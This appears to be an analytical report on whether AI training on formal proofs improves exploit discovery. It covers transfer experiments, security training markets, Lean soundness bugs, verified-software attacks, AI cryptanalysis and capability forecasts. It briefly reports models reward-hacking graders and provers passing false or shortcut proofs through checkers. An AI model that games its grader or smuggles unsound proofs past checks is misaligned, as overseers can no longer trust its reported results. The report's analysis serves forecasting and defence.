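Burnham offers two explanations for why one number summarizes so much about a model. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything and companies pay to improve every ability.

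Progress in AI has sometimes been narrow and sometimes general. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Later, language models trained to predict ordinary web text overtook specialised systems on many language tasks at once. Burnham thinks the Claude component is slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without further investment. He thinks developers' spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, although such training might also generalise well.

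In a deep world, a new proof result is good evidence about exploits, but so is any other hard test the model has not seen. A company could not make a model much better at proofs without also making it better at breaking software. The specialised provers of 2024 and 2025 rule out the strongest form of this view, since AlphaProof could only suggest Lean tactics. Irregular's results also fit it poorly, since GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at exploitation but barely better at evading detection.

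If the link between proving and exploiting is contingent, proof scores still predict exploit scores, but only as long as the companies that pay for mathematical training also pay for training in code and security. Benchmark scores would look nearly the same if training on proofs itself improved exploit discovery, so more correlations will not distinguish the two explanations. Training a model on proofs alone and then testing its ability to find exploits would come much closer to doing so.

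The reason proof and exploit scores rise together matters most when a developer changes its training priorities. Suppose a developer worried about misuse stopped training its models on security tasks but kept training them on proofs. If both skills depend on the same underlying ability, the models would keep getting better at exploits. But if the scores had risen together only because developers trained for both, they would diverge, and a forecast of exploit skill based on the old correlation would be too high.

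## Does training on proofs improve exploit discovery?

One way to test whether training on proofs improves exploit discovery is to train one copy of a model on proofs, leave another copy unchanged, and test both on exploits. Three published studies partly address this question. They trained models on mathematics problems with checkable final answers instead of formal proofs, and tested them on programming instead of security. Some skill carried over, but the amount varied so much between models and tasks that it would be rash to assume skill would also carry over to exploits.

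### One training method for both fields

Developers can use the same kind of reinforcement learning for proofs and exploits. The model attempts a problem several times, an oracle checks each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely. All three studies used a version called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each attempt's score with the average for the same problem. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed and each success earns one point, the average is 0.25. Training then pushes the model towards the 4 successes, which are 0.75 above the average, and more gently away from the 12 failures, which are 0.25 below it. If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

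The problems therefore can't be too easy or too hard. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. If its chance per attempt is 0.1%, that falls to 1.6%. Most models have an even lower chance of writing a complete browser exploit, so a developer who rewarded only complete exploits would teach them almost nothing.

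Brumley (2026), in *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities*, describes how to get around this by starting with easier goals. A model first learns to locate a flaw, then to cause a crash, then to read and write memory, and finally to run code of its choosing. The targets also get harder, from toy programs to well-defended ones. Seed-Prover's lemmas serve a similar purpose in mathematics, because a model can earn a reward for proving part of a theorem it cannot yet finish.

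Rewards are harder to design for security than for proofs. Brumley warns that if every crash earns the same reward, a model keeps returning to the easiest flaw in the program. Removing the other flaws in advance doesn't work well either. He says half of the hand-made programs in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge contained vulnerabilities the organisers had not intended. His solution is to ask the model for every flaw, and to score both the share of known flaws it finds and the share of its submissions that work. If a program has five known flaws and a model submits ten inputs that all trigger the same one, it has found only 20% of them. Lean avoids the problem because each theorem is a separate target, so proving an easy theorem again earns no reward for a hard one.

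Training problems for security are also harder to produce than those for proofs. AlphaProof's team used a language model to produce about 80 million formal statements, whereas each security exercise needs working software, a flaw that someone has already reproduced, and a reliable way to check success. If practice at proofs did improve exploit discovery, developers would have a vast supply of easily produced training problems for it, whether or not they intended to train that skill.

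### What practice at proofs could teach

The most obvious skill that might transfer is reasoning for a long time without a mistake, which long proofs and long exploits both require. Provers that work in a loop with Lean also get practice at reading error messages, abandoning failed approaches and keeping the parts that worked, all of which an agent needs to do when developing an exploit.

A model does not learn from proofs how a particular program arranges its memory, what a network protocol allows, how to use a debugger, or how a live system behaves under load. Brumley describes a teenager who moved from mathematics competitions to hacking and came second in picoCTF, a contest with about a million high-school entrants. Two years later he won at Pwn2Own, one of the most prestigious hacking competitions. Mathematical ability may well have helped him, but he learned security by looking up what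 each problem required, reading other people's solutions and imitating them.

Unlike that student, a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about memory, protocols and debuggers before it is trained on proofs. Proof training would only have to make the model better at using this knowledge.

### Training on mathematics, testing on code

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 public models that were good at mathematics and found that most had not become better at other things. To find out why, they trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an Alibaba model, on the same mathematics problems in two ways. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct final answer. The others learned by supervised fine-tuning, which here meant imitating a larger model's worked solutions.

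On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the score from 29.7% to 40.6%, while imitating worked solutions lowered it to 21.9% or 23.5%, depending on the style of the solutions. The reinforcement learning result is evidence that mathematical practice can improve programming, but none of the tests covered security.

A later study suggests that the gain was not very robust. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model on 48,000 problems from the same collection. They also trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on those problems, and another copy of the Qwen model on those problems plus 5,000 coding problems. The table shows percentage scores before and after reinforcement learning.

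| Test | Qwen, before | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, mathematics and code | Gemma, before | Gemma, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 46.2 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 36.7 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 30.2 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| ToolUse (calling outside tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 43.3 | 52.6 |

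Training on mathematics improved Qwen's programming a little and Gemma's hardly at all. It made Qwen worse at tool use, which any exploit-writing agent depends on, but made Gemma better at it. The training also improved Gemma's mathematics much less than Qwen's, which may explain why Gemma's programming barely improved but would not explain why its tool use did.

Measured gains also depend on how researchers test the untrained model. On ACPBench, a test of planning, Huan and colleagues recorded a rise from 10.7% to 65.4% after reinforcement learning. Cheng, Huang and colleagues got a similar final score, 66.1%, but measured the same untrained model at 54.3%. Much of the larger gain probably arose because the first test did not accept the form of the untrained model's answers. Anyone who tests an untrained model on exploits faces the same problem, because almost any training could teach the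 model to follow the instructions.

### Harder tasks gain less

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained older Qwen models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from a single field (mathematics, code, science, logic, tables or what they call simulation), then tested each trained model in all six. Scores in mathematics, code and science improved after training on other fields, but scores in logic, tables and simulation improved much less unless the model had trained on that field.

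Simulation is the closest of the six to exploit discovery. Its exercises give the model a short program and ask it to predict the output, or to find an input that would produce a given output, without running the program. Exploit writers also look for inputs that produce a particular result, but on a much larger scale. If training on mathematics does little to improve performance even on these short programs, it seems less likely to greatly improve exploit discovery.

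Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that mathematics, code and science benefited because the models had seen so much of them in their original training text, and reinforcement learning on any subject helped bring that knowledge out. It isn't clear whether exploit discovery was covered as well. There are many public write-ups of familiar flaws, but probably far fewer records of someone controlling a corrupted program through a long series of steps. If their explanation is right, training on proofs should help more with recognising flaws than with exploiting them. The resemblance between long proofs and long exploits suggested the opposite, and these experiments do not settle which is right.

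Training in other fields readily improved scores on easy programming tests, but improved them considerably less on LiveCodeBench and hardly at all on the hardest tests. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model either on a full range of mathematics problems or mainly on hard ones. Training mainly on hard problems led to a higher score on AIME 2024 (21.7% instead of 15.8%) but a lower score on HumanEval, a set of simple coding tasks (73.1% instead of 82.3%). Formal proofs and exploits are both at the hard end of their fields, so neither result is encouraging for transfer between them.

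These models were small by 2026 standards. Their training also gave them no practice in reading a checker's errors or repairing a failed attempt, two of the habits most likely to carry over, because in the mathematics exercises the model just wrote an answer and received a reward. An agent trained in Lean, where it sees errors after each edit, might transfer more of what it learned to exploit development than any of these models did to programming.

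### How a helpful habit can become a harmful one

Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer an explanation for conflicting results. They divide solving a problem into choosing a strategy and carrying it out, and argue that reinforcement learning mainly changes the choice. In their simplified mathematical model, training keeps only the strategies with the most support from the practice problems. If several strategies tie, they keep their relative frequencies.

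Suppose a model checks a suspected bug by tracing the code case by case 20% of the time, looking for a general argument 30% of the time, and running the program 50% of the time. Suppose also that tracing and general arguments work equally well on written mathematics problems, and running things works less well. Training on those problems then removes the habit of running things and leaves the other two strategies in the same proportion. If only tracing works on a certain bug, the chance of choosing a good strategy doubles, from 20% to 20 ÷ (20 + 30) = 40%. If tracing and running both work, it falls from 70% to 40%. If only running works, it falls from 50% to zero. The same training can therefore help with one vulnerability and hurt with another. Practice in Lean, where the model repeatedly runs its work through a checker, might instead strengthen the habit of running things.

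The researchers compared solutions to 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts at each. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as the theory implies. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in any of the untrained model's 16 attempts at that question. Some of these strategies may have been too rare to appear in 16 attempts until training made them common.

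Repeated attempts can make up for a poor choice of strategy. In a separate run on CodeContests with slightly different settings, mathematics training raised Qwen's success rate on a single attempt from 19.7% to 25.8%. The untrained model reached 32.3% with four attempts, so three extra attempts helped more than the training did. With 1,024 attempts, the two models were almost equal, at 63.1% and 63.7%. A bug-hunter with a good crash detector can make many attempts, so transfer of this size would hardly matter to them.

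Transfer might matter more where successes are rare. Mathematics training raised the Qwen model's success over 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a puzzle it seldom solved before that training. Most models also almost never escape a browser's sandbox, however often they try.

### Does security practice improve mathematics?

If proofs and exploits draw on a shared skill, training on exploits should also improve proofs. The nearest evidence again comes from ordinary code. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues added the 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training, its score rose from 33.1% to 46.2% on AIME 2024 and from 25.2% to 31.4% on AIME 2025. Both versions trained for the same number of steps, so the version trained with code did better at mathematics despite practising it less. The difference between two training runs could be due to chance, but the gain is larger than any that programming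 got from mathematics training in the same study.

*Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes the model as OpenAI's first directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities, though this was not a controlled experiment. The model scored 77.6% on capture-the-flag challenges, up from 67.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software repair, barely changed, from 56.4% to 56.8%. However, its score on Terminal-Bench, a test of working at a command line, rose from 64.0% to 77.3%, and its score on a test of operating a desktop computer rose from 38.2% to 64.7%. Better use of computers could therefore account for the security gain by itself. The announcement gives no mathematics scores, so it provides no evidence about transfer to proofs.

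### Did anyone train Mythos Preview to hack?

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published two months later on April 7, instead attributes Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities to its "strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". Claw Times quotes the company as saying, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." Anthropic said they came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

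If that is right, transfer into exploit discovery can be very large. Claw Times reports that in one test on the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview produced 181. The controlled studies, which trained models on a much smaller scale than Anthropic does, found no gain close to this size.

Anthropic's statement is narrower than some retellings of it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks at all. But Anthropic's wording would also allow for general coding practice that included security problems, as long as the model was not explicitly trained to write exploits. Fixing a vulnerability, for instance, is ordinary software work, and a developer can hardly fix one without understanding how the code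 goes wrong.

The company's account doesn't single out proofs either. *Claude Mythos Preview* (Bennett, 2026) reports that the score on the 2026 US mathematical olympiad, where contestants write full proofs in prose, rose from 42.3% for Opus 4.6 to 97.6% for Mythos Preview. On SWE-bench, another test of software repair, the score rose from 80.8% to 93.9%, which cut the failures by about two-thirds. Because proofs, coding and exploits all improved in the same release, proof training may have contributed to the exploits through "reasoning", or the improvement may have come almost entirely from coding practice. Only Anthropic could find out, by training versions of the model with one kind of training left out.

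The commentator uberdavid argues in *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter* that large-scale reinforcement learning on code rewards a model for cheating. If the program that grades the work has a flaw, a model can earn points by exploiting it, and so gets practice at finding unstated assumptions and breaking them. This is speculative, but if such practice is what produced the exploit skill, proof training should be one of the worst ways to acquire it, because Lean's kernel leaves far fewer openings than a typical set of software tests.

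### A market in hacking lessons

Whether or not Mythos Preview's security skill emerged without specific training, developers can now train models for security directly. Bugcrowd, a security company where Brumley is chief AI and science officer, says it builds training environments for some of the leading AI laboratories. Its exercises use real flaws in open-source software and cover finding a flaw, triggering it, taking control of the program, patching it, and checking new code for mistakes. Brumley says some customers receive up to 10,000 environments a month.

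These are a seller's claims, and neither source names the buyers or shows how much the models improved. Still, a supply of that size makes it harder to attribute a later model's exploit score to general reasoning alone. Brumley, who also co-wrote ExploitBench, says his team uses benchmarks to find where the best models fail, then builds exercises to get them past that point. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench might reflect better reasoning, targeted practice or both.

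The market fits the "contingent" explanation of why benchmark scores rise together, in which developers pay for each skill separately. Companies would have little reason to buy thousands of security exercises a month if training on a few more theorems improved exploit discovery as much. But training on proofs could still help. Companies might buy the exercises because direct practice is faster, as it would be for a good mathematician who wanted to become a hacker.

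Training directly on exploit exercises also makes proof scores a less reliable warning of progress in exploitation. A laboratory could buy a large set of these exercises, train its model on them, and sharply improve the model's exploitation ability while its Lean results stay the same.

### What a specialist can and cannot show

AlphaProof and the fuzzers show that a system can be good at proving theorems without being good at finding exploits, and vice versa, but not whether practice at one would improve the other in a model that can already do some of both.

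The useful comparison is between a specialised prover and the general model it was built from. If the two differed only in proof training and the prover were better at finding exploits, transfer would be the natural explanation. If the prover did no better, the result would be harder to interpret, because specialising can damage a model's other abilities. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen to imitate worked mathematics, its AIME 2024 score rose from 14.3% to 63.0%, far above what reinforcement learning achieved, but its ToolUse score fell from 30.9% to 4.1%. Given a debugger and a faulty program, that model would probably fail at using the debugger before its reasoning mattered, so its failure wouldn't show whether mathematics and exploitation share a skill.

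Cheng, Hao and colleagues compared mathematical specialists with a generalist on code, but not on security. They trained the generalist, Guru, on all six fields, from the same base model as Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model trained mainly on mathematics. Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 47.5% on AIME 2024, against 34.9% for Guru. Guru did better on LiveCodeBench, with 29.3% against 22.0%, and on CodeI/O, the harder of their input-and-output tests, with 12.6% against 3.8%.

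The specialist's lead in mathematics clearly did not make up for its lack of practice with code. The specialist might still have been better at code than the untrained base model, so this finding does not show that training on mathematics fails to improve coding. But a developer with a fixed training budget would have got more programming skill from programming exercises, and there is little reason to expect exploit discovery to be different.

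## Where proving and attacking meet directly

Some attacks consist largely of mathematics, and some targets are themselves proof checkers. Practice at proofs may do little for exploit discovery in general, but if it helps anywhere, it should help in these cases. They can also be studied in more detail than benchmark scores allow, because the people who found the flaws have usually described how they did it.

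### Breaking the proof checker

A proof assistant is software, so its kernel can have flaws. The most serious is a soundness bug, which lets someone prove a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so one such bug can be enough to "prove" anything. The exploit is itself a proof, and the attacker can test it by running the kernel, because the attack succeeds once the kernel accepts the proof.

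In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found seven ways to prove a falsehood in Rocq with tips from experts, but none in Lean's official kernel. According to Lean's release notes (2026), Patrick Hulin later found a soundness bug in Lean with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and an update on July 22 fixed it. An attacker could use this bug only by running hostile code in the same process as the kernel, and such code already had simpler ways to get a false proof accepted.

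Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Openwall (2026) reports that Lean's kernel and an independent checker called Nanoda both accepted the disproof. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers pushed a fix an hour later, according to the official account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

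The kernel had failed to check part of one kind of definition. Nanoda did not have that bug, but Lean's notes on the fix (2026) explain that a single proof can exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in Nanoda, as Kumar demonstrated. Running several kernels, as people did for the Riemann proof, therefore makes it much harder, but not impossible, to get a false proof accepted.

Openwall quotes de Moura as saying that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." The August release of Lean (2026) included five soundness fixes, counting the two from July. Two of the five bugs could get past comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs, unless the user also ran an outside checker.

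Exploiting a bug in Lean's kernel takes knowledge of Lean's logic, which a model could well learn by practising proofs. But finding the bug means noticing that the kernel's code lacks a check, which is ordinary vulnerability discovery. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* classifies the flaw as type confusion, in which a program treats one kind of data as another. Type confusion also causes many browser flaws, but knowing Lean's logic would not help anyone attack a browser.

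In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security company Trail of Bits describes finding another flaw in Lean while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review, not while trying to prove anything. The flaw was outside the kernel, in a function that extracts part of a string. For an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. Lean has an optional shortcut that runs compiled code and trusts the result. With it, Trail of Bits could prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Listing the proof's axioms would have revealed the shortcut.

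Models already take this shortcut when a harness allows it. Moalla and colleagues had to discard 35 proofs that relied on it, all of which AxProverBase had accepted. Those proofs were not necessarily false, but they suggest how training on proofs could teach a kind of hacking if the grading program has a soundness bug. The events of July show that even Lean's kernel leaves some openings.

Two specialists in formal proof have bet $256 on whether AI will fool experts with a flawed Lean proof within a year. To count, the proof must pass comparator and survive at least two days of scrutiny by experienced Lean programmers. Both specialists expect AI to find more bugs in Lean. The one betting that experts won't be fooled thinks such tricks are fragile and Lean offers so many ways to inspect a suspicious proof that experts would catch it sooner.

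### Wrong statements and unproved code

A proof can also fail to protect anything because it proves the wrong statement. When h1, the simple prover built around a general model, attempted open problems from Formal Conjectures, it found short disproofs that exposed errors in how several problems had been formalized. One was a version of the Poincaré conjecture about smooth four-dimensional spaces. The Lean statement lacked the usual condition that any two points can be separated from each other, so it also covered spaces that the conjecture excludes. Some of those spaces were counterexamples, which disproved the Lean statement but had no bearing on the conjecture itself.

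Moalla and colleagues also describe problems that let the prover fill in the answer. If a problem asks for the largest possible size of some set, a prover could answer "the largest possible size of the set", which would make the theorem trivially true. Moalla and colleagues did not count such solutions.

The disproofs clearly relied on proving skill, since disproving a statement means proving its negation. Finding a case that the author overlooked is also much like noticing that the sum of two lengths can overflow to a small number. But a formal conjecture is usually only a few lines long, and the prover knows exactly which statement to attack, which a bug-hunter often does not.

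Verified software can have a similar gap between what someone proved and what users need. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an April attempt to break the verified version of the compression library zlib that AI agents had written in Lean. One of the library's main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not assume the code had no bugs, then told Claude to attack it. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and completed 105 million runs.

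They found no memory errors in the library's own code, but they found two flaws outside the proofs. One was in the part that reads archive files, which no theorem covered. It used the size given in a file's header without checking it, so a tiny file with an enormous size in its header could exhaust the computer's memory and crash the program. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program depends on. When a program requested close to the maximum possible amount of memory, the runtime added 24 bytes to the request and the sum wrapped round, as in the faulty length check described earlier. The program then received a buffer that was far too small.

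Claude found these flaws with fuzzers and other standard bug-hunting tools, so the attack did not rely on proving skill. How much proving helped the defence is harder to judge. Lean prevents most memory errors in any program written in it, verified or not, so the clean result is not due entirely to the proofs. The theorem about compression also covers only files that the library's own compressor produced, whereas an attacker would send a file built by hand.

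### Looking for bugs by trying to prove there are none

Someone who tries to prove that a faulty program is correct should eventually get stuck at the fault. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, has looked for faults this way since 2025. Monad's computers agree on the order of transactions before carrying them out, so they accept each transaction based on slightly outdated balances. The software therefore reserves part of each user's balance for fees. The company wanted to prove that users can always pay the fee for an accepted transaction, because accepting one whose fee could not be paid would halt the chain.

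While writing the proof by hand in July 2025, Category Labs staff found that the design checked only the sender's balance, although a transaction could also drain someone else's account. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 read the same design document and missed this bug, but found a different and perhaps subtler one. Category Labs also tested models on two other known bugs: a flaw in a design that let users change the size of their reserve, and a C++ bug that appeared only when transactions ran in parallel in a certain order.

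| Bug | Model | Ordinary review | With a proof task or formal specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the reserve | GPT-5.2 | Not reported | Found on request, after proving a different design |
| Changing the reserve | Claude Opus 4.6 | Missed | Found during a proof attempt |
| Changing the reserve | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Missed, with false alarms | Found by reading an old proof |
| Changing the reserve | GPT-5.4 | Found | Not reported |
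| Changing the reserve | Claude Opus 4.8 | Found | Not reported |
| Parallel transactions | Claude Opus 4.8 | Missed | Found when asked for a counterexample |

The last row suggests that the formal specification helped more than the proof. Category Labs gave Opus 4.8 a formal specification of the C++ function and first asked for an informal proof that the function met it. The model missed the bug and wrote a bogus proof. When asked for a counterexample to the same specification, it found the bug. Category Labs has often seen agents spend days trying to prove a false statement, then find a counterexample at once when asked for one. The useful skill seems to be finding counterexamples to a specification, which proof benchmarks hardly measure because nearly all of their statements are true.

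A completed proof attempt can still expose errors that a review misses. While proving another C++ function correct, the team found that it read two adjacent blocks of memory as if they were one. C++ forbids this even when the blocks are adjacent, so a compiler could have produced code that gave wrong results. Opus 4.8 missed the problem even with a hint to look for this type of error. It is unclear whether an attacker could have exploited the error.

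Category Labs has invested heavily in verification and is hiring for it, so it has reason to favour the method. It chose bugs it already knew about, and it says its sample is too small for firm conclusions. Newer models also found the reserve bug without any proof, although they may have seen earlier discussions of it in training. A fairer test would use code with unpublished flaws and give one model equal budgets for ordinary review, searching for counterexamples and writing proofs.

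### When the mathematics is the attack

Cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes, is the clearest case of mathematical skill producing attacks. A cryptanalytic attack uses a weakness in the method of encryption, rather than the programmer's mistake that a software exploit relies on, so it works even against a program with no bugs.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK, a method of signing digital documents. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist attacks by quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Mathematicians already knew that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's structure would make an attack easier, but they didn't know whether anyone could find one. Mythos Preview found one by studying the literature, reasoning about the mathematics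 and running experiments.

The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised it knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps in an attack fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Attacks on larger keys remained infeasible, and nobody had deployed HAWK. Its designers withdrew it from the competition, as Wetmore (2026) notes in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*.

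Mythos Preview also improved the best attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, but it works on only 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds and would require the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, which is impossible in practice. At first the model made no attempt, on the grounds that the problem was hopeless, and the researcher had to keep prompting it to look for something new.

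The model took about a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers then took nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because they could run it and see that it worked. Formal proof should therefore help most with attacks that need too much computation to run, since people can only verify those by checking the argument for them. Such attacks pose no immediate threat.

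Forecasters can use CryptanalysisBench to measure progress in cryptanalysis directly instead of inferring it from proof scores. Researchers from Anthropic and several universities released the benchmark, which contains 191 tasks, in July. According to The Hacker News (2026), five models broke 65% to 86% of its easier schemes and 6 to 12 of its full-strength ones.

RSA, an older and widely used method, depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers into primes. In November, Google DeepMind's agents worked with cryptographers to find cheaper ways to forge signatures and factor keys for 1024-bit RSA, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that computing costs fell by a factor of 3.5 and that one forgery needs four billion requests.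 The practical effect was small. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) had already described a practical forgery against 1024-bit keys in September and noted that they were deprecated. Kovacs reported that keys of 2048 bits or more remained secure.

Progress in factoring numbers can happen independently of progress in proving theorems about factoring. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) describes how Stephen Weis used Claude in September to adapt existing software to graphics processors and factored an 896-bit number in ten days. This took engineering but no new theorem. In November, AI-written papers from Google proved how long the best-known factoring method takes, without the unproven assumptions of earlier estimates. *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (BigGo Finance, 2026) cites an industry expert who pointed out that this did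 not make the method faster.

Theorems sometimes lead to attacks. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, mentions new attacks on some codes designed to resist quantum computers. The attacks use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain computing problems must take. They are only slightly faster than exponential, so the example shows that pure mathematics can contribute to cryptanalysis, but not that it quickly leads to practical attacks.

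Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that CIRG's main subject was a separate quantum attack found by unreleased Claude models. The attack would weaken the new US standards if someone scaled the standards up in a particular way. Against the standards at their actual size, it needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are already far from practical. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthened the case for a related family of codes, so the mathematical work also helped defenders.

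The most serious findings are still secret. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had helped their researchers find weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the new post-quantum standards were unaffected. But both companies now plan to replace their own systems in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had called for a faster change, as Shao (2026) reports in *Days after Anthropic’s cryptography breakthrough, NSA urges national security systems to speed*.

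Outsiders cannot tell how much these discoveries depended on proofs, because the companies have withheld their methods. Still, mathematical progress is better evidence about future cryptanalysis than about any other kind of attack, because cryptanalysis is mathematical work. The relevant skill is mathematical research in general, and writing Lean proofs is only part of it. Mathematical progress is weak evidence about how quickly models will improve at exploiting browsers or operating-system kernels.

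### Could cheaper proofs make attacks rarer?

Better proving could also leave attackers fewer bugs to exploit. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues for proving that critical software has no bugs of certain kinds. Such proofs used to take too much work for most projects, but AI can now write much of them. Galois points to Mozilla, which used Mythos Preview and other models to help fix 423 Firefox security bugs in a single month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois finds this alarming because attackers can use similar models and need only one bug, while defenders have to find them all.

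Galois, a verification company, stands to gain from this argument, but the premise that patching won't remove every bug can be tested. Category Labs relays a suggestion to estimate how many bugs remain with a method ecologists use to count frogs in a pond. Suppose one model finds 40 bugs in a program, another finds 50, and 20 bugs are on both lists. The second model found half of the first one's bugs, so it probably found about half of all the bugs, which implies a total of about 100. Together the models found 70 different bugs, so about 30 remain. If both models tend to find the same easy bugs, the true number left is higher.

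There is also some evidence that proofs are taking less work. The proof about Monad's fees took four person-weeks in 2025, and Category Labs thinks it would take less than one with current agents. The company now aims to verify the whole program that carries out Monad's transactions.

The strongest reply to Galois is that somebody still has to decide what to prove. A rule specific to one product, such as who may see an invoice, has to come from the people who run the business. Category Labs finds that the human bottleneck is shifting from writing proofs to judging whether theorems state the right thing. A better prover cannot supply a rule that nobody thought of, though it can expose one that contradicts itself or fails in an odd case, as h1 did.

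Verified code also runs on top of code that nobody has verified. In the zlib case, attackers can ignore the proved part and look for bugs in the runtime or the archive reader. The proof about Monad's fees assumes seven properties of the underlying transaction engine and covers only one of the two programs that have to enforce the rule. The strength of the cryptography is another assumption, since proving that a program implements a cipher correctly gives no protection if the cipher itself is weak.

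The amount of old code is another obstacle. The final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge alone involved 54 million lines, and the proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel was many times longer than the C code it covered. Agents wrote 13 million lines of proof for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, so length may no longer be the main problem. But Fermat's Last Theorem needed only one short statement, which experts had already checked, whereas old software would need thousands of specifications. Much of that software would also fail its proofs, and someone would have to repair it without breaking the programs that depend on it.

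Whether successful attacks become rarer depends on how much exposed code people verify. Suppose better proving doubles the number of successful attacks on each unverified system, and verification stops all attacks on verified systems. If people verify a tenth of the systems, attacks rise to 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 times their old level, and if they verify three-quarters, attacks fall to 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 times that level. The break-even point is half the systems, and it would be higher if attackers moved from verified systems to unverified ones.

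Attackers would also benefit sooner, because they can use a better model the day they get access to it, while defenders have to write, test and install a verified replacement for an old program.

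## How far to move a forecast, and which tests would settle it

Before attackers get hold of a model, defenders need to know what it will be able to do. Forecasters have tried to predict hacking scores from general measures of AI progress, and their record shows that such predictions can be far off.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted benchmark scores in two steps. They fitted a straight line to the best models' Elo ratings by release date, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts an Elo rating into a benchmark score. For January 2026, they predicted that the best agents would score 66% on Cybench, the set of professional-level hacking challenges, and 87% on SWE-bench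 Verified, which tests software repair. The best scores at the end of 2025 were 82% and 80.9%. Both predictions used the same estimate of general progress, but the one for hacking was 16 points too low and the one for software was about 6 points too high.

One forecast put the first 90% score on Cybench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, and Anthropic later reported a perfect score for that model on the 35 of Cybench's 40 challenges that Anthropic runs. Even if Opus 4.6 had failed the other five, it would have scored 87.5%, so models probably reached 90% before the interval began.

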